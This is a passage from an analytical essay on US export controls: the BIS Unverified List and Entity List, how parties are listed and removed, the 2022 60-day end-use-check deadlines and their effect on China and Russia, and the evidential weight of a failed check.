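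If the contractor had been buying a controlled component under the exception for shipments of limited value, the Ohio firm would now have to apply for a licence and wait. Some suppliers would do that for a good customer, but many would suggest buying elsewhere.

### Getting off the list

A listed party can ask to be removed by writing to the director of BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis with its reasons and information that supports its bona fides. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement decides and replies in writing. The party can't appeal a refusal through the EAR's ordinary appeals procedure, and section 744.15 sets no deadline for the decision.

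Only the Commerce Department is involved in the Unverified List. The Departments of State and Defense also review requests to leave the Entity List, as do Energy and Treasury where appropriate (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

A listed party can start the removal process with documents, but documents alone are normally not enough. BIS removes a party once it has verified the party's bona fides by completing a pre-license check or a post-shipment verification, so an official normally has to repeat the check that failed or do a similar one. Steptoe advises listed parties to explain their business and the transactions in question, offer invoices, shipping records and any end-use certificates, and set up a written export compliance programme. These steps should make a visit go better. It is less clear whether a party can be removed if it has permanently lost track of an old shipment but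 can account for everything since. The regulation doesn't say that the successful check must concern the original goods, although clause 4 of the statement suggests that BIS would ask about them.

If a listed party's host government won't cooperate, BIS may make an exception and accept another way of verifying the party. BIS gives the example of the US exporter visiting at the listed party's request and reporting its findings to the US government. This is better than leaving an honest company stuck on the list because of its government, but the exporter wants to make the sale, so BIS has reason to treat its report with some caution.

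Many parties are removed from the Unverified List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted on 35 Entities* describes how BIS removed 35 on 22 August 2023, including 33 whose bona fides it had verified. The other two, both Russian, had been added to the Entity List, so removal from the Unverified List isn't always good news for the party.

### Who is on it now

BIS changed the list four times between the start of 2024 and July 2026. The January 2024 figures below come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted on Three Entities*, and the July figures come from the same firm's *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*. The October figure is from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). The April 2025 totals come from Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025), and the reasons for that month's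 removals come from PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List*.

| Change | Added | Removed after verification | Removed because on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| July 2024 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| October 2024 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2025 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 39 | 14 | 2 |

The 18 parties added in April 2025 included six companies in Finland, several in towns close to the Russian border, and five in China. Small Leopard Electronics, the party that moved to the Entity List, had been on both lists for six months before BIS removed it from the Unverified List.

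In July 2026 the list had 186 entries. Of these, 102 were in China, including Hong Kong, 29 in the United Arab Emirates, 12 in Türkiye and nine in Finland. Malaysia had three and Singapore had one, a company that BIS listed in 2016.

BIS added 59 of the 186 entries in or before June 2016, including 15 in the first batch of June 2014. Some of these companies have probably closed, and others may have concluded that they don't need American goods enough to ask for a visit. Still others may find it easier to register a new company than to get the old one removed from the list, as the Hong Kong entries suggest. Three companies there share one office suite on Nathan Road, and the entry for Ling Ao Electronic Technology has grown to nine addresses over five notices.

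As of July 2026, BIS had not changed the list since 25 April 2025. It was completing well over a thousand checks a year, and it's hard to believe that all of them succeeded. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) notes that the Entity List also had no additions or removals in the first half of 2026, so the pause may reflect a general reluctance to list anyone more than the results of checks. A supplier that uses the list to learn which buyers failed a check is relying on old information.

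### WuXi Biologics

On 8 February 2022 BIS listed 33 parties in China. They included a laboratory at Hunan University, an engineering department at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chipmaking machines. The rule took effect on the day of publication. BIS did not have to consult the public first, because export-control law exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment.

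Two of the 33 belonged to WuXi Biologics, a large company that develops and manufactures biological drugs for other firms. One was its company in the city of Wuxi and the other was a subsidiary in Shanghai. The group's Hong Kong-listed shares fell by more than a fifth that day before a trading halt.

Formally, very little had happened. BIS had not accused the group of diverting anything, and American suppliers could still sell to the two companies, with a signed statement for ordinary goods and a licence for controlled ones. BIS removed the Wuxi company from the list in October 2022 and the Shanghai company that December, after about eight and ten months respectively.

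Some of the fall was probably fear of delays to equipment, but investors also had to consider that BIS might take a harsher step, such as adding the company to the Entity List. A drop of 20 per cent would make sense if they saw, for instance, a 40 per cent chance of an event that would halve the company's value. That estimate looks too pessimistic given how the case ended, but shareholders had little to go on because the notice contained no specific reasons. One company's share price on one day isn't enough to distinguish these fears from general nervousness about Chinese companies and US policy.

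By July 2026 only four of the 33 were still on the list: an aircraft-engine company in Zhuzhou, an electronics firm in Dongguan, and one company each in Harbin and Zhengzhou.

### Is a listing a punishment?

BIS presents the list as information. In the 2022 notice, it cited its interest in telling the public that it had been unable to verify a party. International Trade Today's *BIS Unverified List* states that inclusion is "not punitive". There is a fair case for this view, since BIS makes no finding that a listed party broke a rule and imposes no fine, most trade remains legal, and the party can get off the list by passing a check. According to Steptoe, American and other companies regularly trade with listed parties.

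Steptoe also says that a listing can cause serious disruption. The Unverified List is included in the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted parties. Many companies use software that flags anyone on the Unverified List, and many of them avoid flagged customers because they don't know what the list means or how much risk a sale would carry. A cautious compliance officer gains little by approving a small sale to a flagged company and could get into trouble if it goes wrong.

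BIS's cost estimates cover the exporter's paperwork but leave out what the listed party loses when a supplier gives up the sale to avoid that paperwork. That loss is probably the larger cost. In 2013, BIS expected the burden to be minimal, partly because an exporter could copy the statement out of the regulations and send it for signature. PolicyRisk reports that BIS made a similar estimate for the April 2025 changes.

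Banks' reactions are harder to establish. Section 744.15 puts no duty on banks, but the EAR's general ban on financing known violations gives them some reason to ask questions when a borrower appears on the list. *Unverified and Unsure* (2024), by FinIntegrity, a firm that advises financial institutions, explains the list's significance after the October 2024 additions. Its publication suggests some demand for guidance among banks, but it is not evidence that they close accounts or refuse loans.

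BIS's description is legally accurate but misleading about what will happen to the company. Some commercial harm is useful to BIS, because a party that lost nothing by being listed would have little reason to arrange another visit. Whether it is fair to impose that harm without proof is a separate question. But the harm is uneven. WuXi Biologics had public shareholders, large factories and a name it could not abandon, so it had strong reason to get a check completed. A trading company with a rented room in Kowloon has much less to lose, and may be more likely to have sent the goods somewhere else.

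## From the Unverified List to the Entity List

A company on the Unverified List can still buy most American goods if it signs a form and its suppliers accept the delay, whereas a company on the Entity List may need a licence even for American screws, and BIS will probably refuse it. Before October 2022, the EAR had no explicit route from the first list to the second for a company whose government blocked a check. BIS then created one, with two 60-day deadlines, and ten weeks later it announced that it had verified 26 Chinese parties. US officials credit the deadlines. They may be right, but other things were changing in China at about the same time, and Russia kept refusing checks under the same deadlines.

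### What it takes to list a company

To add a party to the Entity List under section 744.11 of the EAR, US officials need reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The full text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, also covers anyone acting on the party's behalf, but not US persons.

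This is well short of proof. Officials can list a company for what it might do later, without showing that it broke a rule. They do need facts about the particular case, so a general suspicion of, say, Chinese electronics traders shouldn't be enough. The section gives examples of activities that can justify a listing, from supporting terrorists to preventing an end-use check. The broadest is conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, which could apply to a great many companies.

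Axelrod (2023) told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* that the Entity List is "a licensing tool, not an enforcement one". That is a fair description of its legal status and helps explain why the government uses the list so much, with nearly 700 Chinese parties on it at the time. An enforcement case needs much stronger evidence than a listing and takes far longer. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases concerning Russia or Belarus that it opened during the two years of the audit, and that a case generally takes four or five years.

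### How the two lists compare

| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that normally need no licence | Ship once the party signs a UVL statement | Need a licence if the party's entry covers them, and many entries cover everything subject to the EAR |
| Goods that normally ship under a licence exception | Need a licence | Need a licence, with very few exceptions |
| Treatment of licence applications | No special policy | The policy in the party's entry, often a presumption of denial |
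| Who adds a party | BIS | A majority of the End-User Review Committee |
| Who removes a party | One BIS official | The whole committee, unanimously |

The contractor in Penang received a $900 box of cooling fans two weeks late because it was on the Unverified List. If the contractor were added to the Entity List with an entry covering all items, the Ohio firm would have to apply for a licence to ship the same box, and the US government would probably refuse it after some weeks.

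Some Entity List entries also carry a footnote that extends the licence requirement to certain goods made outside the United States with US technology or equipment. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has been subject to such a rule since August 2020. Of the three companies that made hard disk drives at the time, two stopped selling to Huawei. The third, Seagate, continued for another year and became its sole supplier. According to Axelrod, BIS fined Seagate $300 million, more than double its profit on the sales. A supplier that knows of this case is unlikely to look for ways around the rules to keep a listed customer.

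The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put an address on the Entity List as well as a company. Its published version of section 744.16 allows this when, for example, several listed companies share the same premises, and the licence requirement then applies to anyone using that address. This partly deals with trading companies that close and reopen under a new name in the same office, though it could also burden an innocent tenant at the same address.

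Subsidiaries are a bigger gap. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### Who prevented the check

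When a check fails, the consequences depend largely on whose fault it was. A party that prevents the check can go straight onto the Entity List, for example if it refuses to let officials in, gives them false or misleading information, or engages in "dilatory or evasive conduct" that makes the check impossible or useless. BIS doesn't need an express refusal, but it must be able to connect the party's behaviour with the failure of the check.

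The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is supposed to use the Unverified List when it can't establish what happened. Its *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022) explains that a failed check raises concerns about a party but may not supply enough information to meet the Entity List standard.

Suppose the Malaysian data-centre firm with 18 missing servers gives the officer forged receipts from a repair shop. That is false information, and it would justify adding the firm to the Entity List. If the manager honestly can't find the contract for the 12 servers the firm sold, the firm belongs on the Unverified List. If the manager promises the contract for next week, then for the week after, and then stops answering the phone, BIS could reasonably call that evasion.

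The rule on evasion partly removes the incentive to destroy incriminating paperwork. If a manager shreds a contract, that obstructs the check, and the firm can be put on the Entity List for it. But BIS would need some evidence of the shredding. Without it, the officer can't tell whether the contract was destroyed or is missing because the company is badly run.

A company may also have its records ready but be unable to show them because its government won't let the officials visit. Before October 2022, this could put the company on the Unverified List, but the EAR didn't name it as a ground for the Entity List. BIS then added that ground, reasoning that a company nobody can check is at significant risk of diverting goods, whatever its intentions. It also changed the heading of section 744.11, which now covers parties "at significant risk" of acting against US interests as well as parties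 that do so. The text says the circumstances may be outside the company's "own control".

This stretches the standard. The specific fact in such a case is that a ministry has blocked a visit, which is much stronger evidence about the ministry than about the company. BIS's reasoning still has some force, because a government that wanted to protect a diversion scheme would block exactly these visits. The reasoning would be stronger if the government allowed most checks and blocked only a few. When a government blocks all of them, the refusal can't help BIS tell one company from another.

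The example in the rule applies only to companies already on the Unverified List. The general text above it has no such limit, so the committee could arguably add a company directly to the Entity List because of its government's conduct. BIS's policy has been to put companies on the Unverified List first.

### How the committee votes

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member can propose a listing, and the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal unless all the members agree to wait. Adding a party takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing the terms of its entry takes a unanimous vote. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, checked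 for updates in August 2026, has the same voting rules.

Three of the four voting departments can add a company to the list, but all four must agree to remove it. If each department independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a removal, the company would be removed about 82 per cent of the time under a majority rule and about 41 per cent of the time under a unanimity rule. Departments don't vote independently, so the real gap may be smaller, but a company can stay on the list after the case against it has become too weak to win a majority.

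A single department can't always block a removal for good. Any department that disagrees with a decision can take it to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President, and neither the Advisory Committee nor the Board needs unanimity. The listed company has no such right. It can send its reasons and evidence to the End-User Review Committee, but it can't use the EAR's ordinary appeals procedure if that committee turns it down. In practice, it needs at least one department willing to argue for it.

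The committee gives other departments a say, but BIS has a lot of influence over what they vote on. According to Axelrod, the overwhelming majority of nominations come from BIS's own intelligence analysts.

BIS can also restrict a company without consulting the committee, by informing a supplier that its sales to that company need a licence. It can do this orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The requirement binds only the suppliers that BIS informs, so other suppliers can keep selling to the company until it appears on the public list.

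### Sixty days, then sixty more

On 7 October 2022, BIS imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China and added the host-government ground to section 744.11. The same day, Axelrod issued a memorandum, "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks", on how BIS would use this ground. Once BIS requests a check, the host government has 60 days to allow it. If it doesn't, the company can go on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, the company can go on the Entity List.

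For a company already on the Unverified List because of its government, the second period began at once. The table shows the dates for such a company and for one whose check BIS first requested on 7 October. These dates are based on BIS acting on the day each period ends and the committee taking its full 30 days to vote.

| Date | Company already on the Unverified List | Company whose check BIS requests on 7 October |
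|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Second 60 days begin | First 60 days begin |
| 6 December 2022 | BIS can propose the Entity List | BIS can add it to the Unverified List |
| 5 January 2023 | Committee votes by this date | |
| 4 February 2023 | | BIS can propose the Entity List |
| 6 March 2023 | | Committee votes by this date |

A company could therefore go from no restrictions to the harshest ones in about five months, or a little over four if the committee moved quickly. That is very fast compared with an enforcement case, but it may not be fast for a company that needs a foreign ministry, a provincial office and its own lawyers to agree on a date.

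Accounts of the memorandum differ on how firm these deadlines were. Axelrod told the Senate that BIS "may" list a company when each period ends. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, a law firm's summary from the time, describes BIS as committing to add the company to the Unverified List and then start the Entity List process. A firm commitment is a stronger threat, since a ministry that thinks BIS has discretion may wait to see whether it acts. Even with a firm commitment, BIS could promise only to propose an Entity List entry, because it can't decide the committee's vote.

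BIS also didn't tell companies which of them faced the December deadline. On 7 October it added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including ShanghaiTech University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Chemistry and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-owned chipmaker, and gave the same general reason for all of them. Akin Gump and Torres Trade Law both pointed out that nobody outside the government could tell which parties BIS had listed because of Chinese obstruction, and so which ones the deadline applied to.

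A deadline works better when the people under it know that it applies to them, although BIS may have wanted every listed company in China to worry. A university that thinks it is on the list because of a wrong address, for example, will spend its 60 days correcting the address.

### Why a check in China needs the commerce ministry

US end-use checks in China began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. In 2000 the Commerce Department announced that it had completed its 100th check. Norman Mineta, then commerce secretary, called this a good sign of cooperation, which he said helped trade while protecting US security. The checks let US officials see where sensitive goods had gone and made it easier for Chinese buyers to get them. But a hundred checks in about two years was modest, and the visits depended on both governments still finding them worthwhile.

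China's Ministry of Commerce has a role in both some US export licence applications and end-use checks. An exporter seeking a licence to ship more than $50,000 of specifically controlled goods to China generally has to obtain an end-user statement from the ministry, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *China Export Control Information*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* reports that many companies in China have found it "challenging to say the least" to get the ministry to take part in the checks.

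A Chinese company that wants to pass a check therefore has to persuade its own government to schedule one. BIS had no direct power over the ministry, but its deadlines threatened companies the ministry cared about, and BIS presumably expected those companies to press the ministry for a date. State-owned chipmakers and leading universities are better placed to do that than a small machine shop in Changzhou, which faced the same deadline.

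### December 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the results on 15 December 2022, nine days after the deadline for companies already on the Unverified List. Its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) removed 26 Chinese parties and one Pakistani party from the Unverified List because BIS had verified them. BIS said it had done this in cooperation with the Chinese government.

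In the same rule, BIS moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List because the Russian government had prevented timely checks. They were the first companies moved under the new policy, according to JD Supra's *Current State of BIS Export Controls*. Thompson Hine's *BIS Places More Russian Companies on Entity List* (2022) reports that suppliers needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR, could use no licence exceptions, and faced a policy of denial. By January 2024, BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List.

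BIS also announced that week that it was moving YMTC to the Entity List, 69 days after putting it on the Unverified List on 7 October. The reason was the risk of diversion, not the deadlines. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal*, the committee cites information that YMTC might divert goods to Huawei and to Hikvision, a surveillance-camera company, both already on the Entity List. The Commerce Department stated that the listing was unrelated to the prevention of an end-use check. YMTC therefore shouldn't count as a company that BIS moved to the Entity List because of Chinese obstruction.

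BIS had put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chipmaking machines, on the Unverified List in February 2022. It later removed the company from that list, apparently as one of the 26 Chinese parties it had verified, and simultaneously added it to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave reasons for the addition that again had nothing to do with a prevented check. BIS's announcement counted a "net total" of 25 Chinese parties coming off its lists, probably because this company moved from one list to the other.

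The two decisions can be consistent, because a check can confirm that a company exists and can account for a particular shipment while officials have other reasons to think that its work harms US security. Still, a Chinese company could reasonably conclude from these events that letting the inspectors in doesn't guarantee much. If that happened often, companies would have less reason to press their ministry for a visit.

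### Did the deadlines change China's behaviour?

BIS officials credited the Unverified List policy with getting end-use checks in China moving again. Axelrod told the Senate in May 2023 that China had not allowed a check for more than two years before the policy, and that BIS had completed over 90 there in the seven months since. He said the policy "led directly" to the improvement. His deputy, Kevin Kurland, said in written testimony that BIS had completed over 130 in the policy's first year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

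The pace of checks may have slowed after the initial rush. Caixin Global's *US Commerce Department Verifies More Chinese Trade Entities After Policy Shift* (2024) reports that Axelrod was still giving a total of more than 130 in late January 2024. At the early rate of about 13 checks a month, the total would have been around 200 by then. The actual number could have been well above 130, but officials who want to advertise a success don't usually understate it by much.

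Figures for post-shipment verifications also show a jump. They come from a second 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, which concerned China and Hong Kong. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
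|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

Fiscal year 2023 began six days before Axelrod's memorandum, so the timing fits. But these are checks BIS approved, and it didn't carry out all of them. BIS has little reason to approve visits it expects the ministry to block, and once the ministry starts allowing them, BIS has a backlog to work through. The numbers therefore reflect BIS's plans as well as China's cooperation. They also include Hong Kong, which may explain how BIS could approve 84 verifications in fiscal year 2021 while officials described China as closed to such checks.

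The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation. China's two years without checks overlapped with its strict Covid controls, when foreign officials would have had trouble visiting a factory for any purpose. Axelrod noted better cooperation since the lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024), although he may have been saying only when cooperation improved, not why.

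The lockdowns can't easily account for the first results, however. China kept most of its Covid restrictions until December 2022, and BIS announced on 15 December that it had verified the 26 parties, so most of the work must have taken place while the restrictions were still in force. If Covid had been the main obstacle, the checks should have resumed in early 2023. The end of the lockdowns more likely made later visits easier.

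Some verification came before the deadlines, which is more awkward for BIS. The rule of 7 October 2022 also removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List, including WuXi Biologics' company in Wuxi, because BIS had verified them. Those removals can't have been a response to a policy announced the same day. They are also hard to reconcile with the statement that China had allowed no checks for more than two years. BIS might have verified the nine in some other way, or China might have begun to cooperate a little earlier than officials later suggested.

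Akin Gump notes that seven of the nine had been on the list only since February 2022. The Unverified List alone may have prompted some Chinese companies and officials to act, particularly after it drove down WuXi's share price. The memorandum could then have sped up a change already under way. Chinese officials might also have known that a tougher policy was coming, in which case the threat worked before BIS announced the policy. The public record doesn't show whether either explanation is right.

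The chip controls were also announced on the same day as the deadlines, so dates alone cannot separate their effects. The controls greatly raised the value of staying on good terms with BIS for any Chinese company that still could, and they may also have made Chinese officials less inclined to do the United States favours.

Diplomacy probably helped later. The two governments agreed in August 2023 to exchange information about export-control enforcement, and US officials used the first meeting, on 29 August, to explain how they expected end-use checks to work, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023). BIS had completed more than 90 checks by then, so the talks can't explain the initial change, but they may have kept the visits going.

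Officials report how many checks they completed, but the policy would be much easier to judge if they also reported how many they requested, how long the ministry took to answer, and which companies it refused to let them visit. China could have allowed 130 visits to harmless companies and blocked 20 to the ones BIS most wanted to see. The policy would then have failed for the most important companies, but the published total would still be 130.

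The deadlines probably made China cooperate sooner and more widely. After more than two years of refusal, China allowed dozens of checks within months, before the lockdowns ended and before the enforcement talks began. This is one case with no proper comparison, though, and the nine earlier verifications are a reason to think the Unverified List also contributed.

Russia is the closest comparison available, and it responded in the opposite way. But in late 2022 it was fighting a war in Ukraine, and BIS was already refusing licences for high-risk goods. Moving nine companies to a harsher list took little from the Russian government that it hadn't already lost. China still bought around two million shipments a year from the United States, and many of its companies wanted to keep buying. The threat of losing access works only on a government whose companies still have access and that cares whether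 they keep it.

### Whether BIS still applies the policy

BIS still has the power to escalate. The host-government ground remains in section 744.11, and the July 2026 version of the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* warns companies that a prevented check can lead to the Unverified List or the Entity List. It is much less clear that BIS still escalates on a fixed timetable.

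BIS put five Chinese parties on the Unverified List in April 2025. If any of them were listed because their government had blocked a check, their second 60-day period would have ended on 24 June 2025. All five were still on the list in July 2026, and BIS had added no one to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. BIS appears to have stopped applying the policy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because BIS doesn't publish its reasons for individual listings, and the host-government deadline doesn't apply to a company that officials couldn't find.

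The inspector general's audit of checks in China and Hong Kong gives more reason for doubt. It covered 642 verifications that BIS approved from fiscal year 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open after months or years. For 23 of these, involving about $1.75 million of goods, nobody had carried out the check. For most of the other 76, an official had made the visit but a specialist hadn't sent the result to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

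The auditors blamed poor supervision, so Chinese obstruction doesn't appear to be the main explanation. They recommended, among other things, that supervisors make sure specialists tell the export control officers to do the checks. If nobody tells the officer, the ministry never receives a request and the 60 days never begin.

Even when a request went out, BIS was poorly equipped to enforce a deadline. Its case system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open the records one at a time to find one. Managers learned about the 99 open cases from the auditors. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, specialists hadn't put the Chinese party on the internal watch list, which is much simpler than a public listing. BIS corrected this during the audit.

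In his May 2026 response to the audit, Kessler objected to the finding that BIS had not done enough to enforce controls on China, since the auditors had examined only one part of its enforcement work. He accepted both of their recommendations, including one for regular reports to the head of export enforcement on every approved verification. With these reports, BIS would at least know when a deadline had passed. The audit doesn't mention the 60-day periods, and its records end in September 2024, so it can't establish what BIS does now.

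The US government still wants to put pressure on host governments. In its November 2026 rule on AI chips, BIS warns that countries which tolerate evasion of the new controls could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the US export-control system. Companies and individuals involved in the evasion could still be added to the Entity List. Most of these measures would apply to the whole country, so they would put more direct pressure on its government than the 2022 deadlines did, but they would also affect companies that had never received a request for a check.

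## What a failed check proves, and who must prove what

BIS may restrict a company because it broke a rule, because officials think it might, because it kept inspectors out, or because the inspectors couldn't establish anything about it. Suppliers whose screening software flags the company often treat these findings alike, but each needs different evidence and justifies a different response.

### Four findings

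A violation is a past act that the EAR prohibit, such as selling AI servers to a buyer not allowed to have them. Officials need evidence of the act itself, and they usually respond with a fine or a prosecution.

A risk of diversion is a prediction about where goods will go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the Entity List its broad national-security ground in a 2008 rule, *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports*. In that rule, BIS told commenters that a company can be listed for conduct that does not break US law or even involve American goods.

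A company's refusal to cooperate with an end-use check is some evidence of diversion, since a company that has resold its servers has more reason to keep officials out. But an honest company may also refuse because it has promised its customers confidentiality.

When US officials cannot verify a company, they still don't know whether it has done anything wrong. They may have found nobody at the address, or a ministry may never have answered their letter.

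One case can involve several of these findings. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Dentun Elektronik, a Turkish company, on the Entity List. BIS cited Dentun's exports of high-priority US electronics to Russia and its repeated "evasive and dilatory conduct", which had prevented an end-use check. If Dentun later proved that it had never avoided the inspectors, the exports would still be a reason to keep it on the list.

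The Bureau of Industry and Security has sometimes treated two of the findings as one. In its 2013 rule on the Unverified List, it wrote that a company's inability to demonstrate its bona fides "indicates a risk" of diversion. How much risk this failure indicates depends on how often honest companies also fail checks.

### How far a failed check should raise suspicion

A check "fails" here when officials can't verify a company, not when they find proof of diversion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of the companies BIS checks are diverting goods. The check fails for 60 per cent of these companies, because they can't produce the goods or won't let officials in. It also fails for 10 per cent of the honest companies, because they have moved, lost their records or overlooked an email.

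Out of 1,000 companies, 100 are diverting goods and 60 of those fail. The other 900 are honest and 90 of those fail. The share of failing companies that are diverting goods is therefore:

60 ÷ (60 + 90) = 40 per cent

The failed check raises the suspicion from 10 to 40 per cent, which is a good reason to look harder at the company. But 90 of the 150 failing companies are honest, so anyone who treats a failed check as proof of diversion will be wrong more often than right. A passed check lowers the suspicion to just under 5 per cent, since 40 diverting companies and 810 honest ones pass.

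If the host government blocks every check, all 1,000 companies fail, including the 100 that are diverting goods. A company that fails is therefore still 10 per cent likely to be diverting goods. The failure is not evidence of diversion, because the check would have failed whatever the company was doing.

The table adds two variations, also invented.

| Situation | Diverting companies that fail (of 100) | Honest companies that fail (of 900) | Suspicion after a failure |
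|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checks | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Government blocks every check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Government blocks half the checks on diverting companies and a fifth of those on honest ones | 50 | 180 | about 22% |
| Ordinary checks, but honest companies keep good records and only 2% fail | 60 | 18 | about 77% |

If a government refuses checks on diverters more often than on other companies, its refusal is some evidence that a company is diverting goods, but weaker evidence than if the company had failed an ordinary check. BIS would also have to know that the government was being selective, which it can learn only if the government allows a fair number of visits.

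Good record-keeping does the most to make a failed check incriminating. Diverting companies fail as often in the last row as in the first, but honest companies in the last row almost never fail, so a failure there is much stronger evidence of diversion. A government that wants to draw conclusions from missing paperwork should therefore tell companies beforehand exactly which papers to keep, and make them cheap to keep.

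A second visit can also help. If the suspicion against a company is 40 per cent and it fails again, the suspicion rises to 80 per cent, provided the second failure is independent of the first. Often it won't be. Officials who return to the same wrong address, for example, will learn nothing new.

Nobody outside BIS knows how often honest companies fail these checks, and BIS may not know either. It could estimate the rate by following up on the companies it couldn't verify. BIS later verified many of the Chinese parties it listed in February 2022, so many of those failures probably had innocent causes. But a company can fix or hide problems between visits, so a later pass doesn't prove that it was honest earlier.

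### Is a small risk enough?

Someone defending BIS could reply that it doesn't need a 40 per cent chance of diversion to refuse a sale, because the decision depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If a diverted shipment does three times as much harm as an honest sale does good, refusing makes sense once the chance of diversion passes 25 per cent. If it does ten times as much harm, which is conceivable for parts that end up in weapons, the threshold is about 9 per cent, and the chance for a company in the country that blocks every check is already higher than that.

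But that company was above the threshold before BIS asked to visit, and so was every similar company that BIS never tried to visit. If a 10 per cent risk is enough to justify a restriction, BIS should restrict every such company, whether or not it blocked a check.

A better reply is that a company nobody can inspect has less to fear if it cheats, so more companies may cheat and the 10 per cent figure would be too low. That seems plausible to me, but it applies to every company in the country. It supports stricter licensing for the whole country, or for the most sensitive goods going there, and it gives no reason to single out the few companies whose checks BIS happened to request.

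The 2022 criterion does little to distinguish one company from another. As JD Supra quotes it, the End-User Review Committee must have "sufficient concern" to believe that reviewing shipments to the company in advance would help BIS prevent violations. Advance review would help BIS prevent violations by almost any buyer.

A listing after a general refusal therefore needs a different defence, namely that it gives the company and its government a reason to let inspectors in. That may be a good defence, but it depends on the listing's effects, not on whether the company is guilty.

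### Putting pressure on a government through its companies

Laid out in full, the defence has six premises:

1. BIS needs checks in the country, and the host government can allow them.
2. A listing costs the company something that it wants to keep.
3. The company can persuade its government to allow the check, or the government cares enough about the company to act unprompted.
4. The government values the company's trade more than whatever it gains by keeping inspectors out.
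5. Once the check takes place, an honest company escapes the restrictions.
6. The additional checks are worth the harm to honest companies, and no milder measure would produce them.

Little in premises 1 and 2 is open to dispute. A company that buys nothing from the United States won't mind a listing, but BIS would have had little reason to check it.

Premise 3 is doubtful for small firms, which have little influence over a ministry. In some countries, a business would also take a risk by urging the security services to admit American officials. If the purpose is pressure, BIS would do best to list companies with political influence, whether or not they are likely to divert goods. This could gradually draw BIS's attention away from the buyers it most needs to check.

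Premise 4 fails if the state doesn't care whether its companies are listed. Russia let BIS move nine Russian companies to the Entity List in December 2022 rather than allow the checks. A government that wants its industry to stop depending on American parts might even benefit from a listing, since it pushes the company towards domestic suppliers. China's response was more encouraging. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022) reports that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, saw a "change in attitude" at the Chinese commerce ministry within two months of the new policy. He had an interest in the policy's success, but the completed checks that followed support his account.

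Premise 5 holds better for the Unverified List than for the Entity List. A company normally leaves the Unverified List when it passes a check. On the Entity List, a successful check doesn't oblige the committee to do anything, and one department can hold up the removal. The threat of the Entity List therefore gives a government a good reason to cooperate before the 60-day deadlines run out, but a much weaker one afterwards. BIS could fix this by promising to remove a company as soon as the check succeeds, if a blocked check was the only reason for listing it.

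Premise 6 raises the moral objection that innocent parties are harmed. With the numbers above, 90 of every 100 companies listed after a general refusal would be honest. Listing them would also hurt their employees and American suppliers. A commenter warned BIS in 2008 that foreign manufacturers might redesign their products to avoid US parts.

The usual answer, that trade measures against a country nearly always hurt people who did nothing wrong, is true. A tariff would hurt more of them, so listing a dozen companies may well be the milder option. But the Entity List, unlike a tariff, labels each company a danger to US national security, and other suppliers and banks will take that label as information about the company. In 2008 BIS assured companies that the committee would list "only entities whose conduct truly merits placement on the Entity List". A listing under the 2022 ground departs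 from that assurance, because the conduct is a ministry's.

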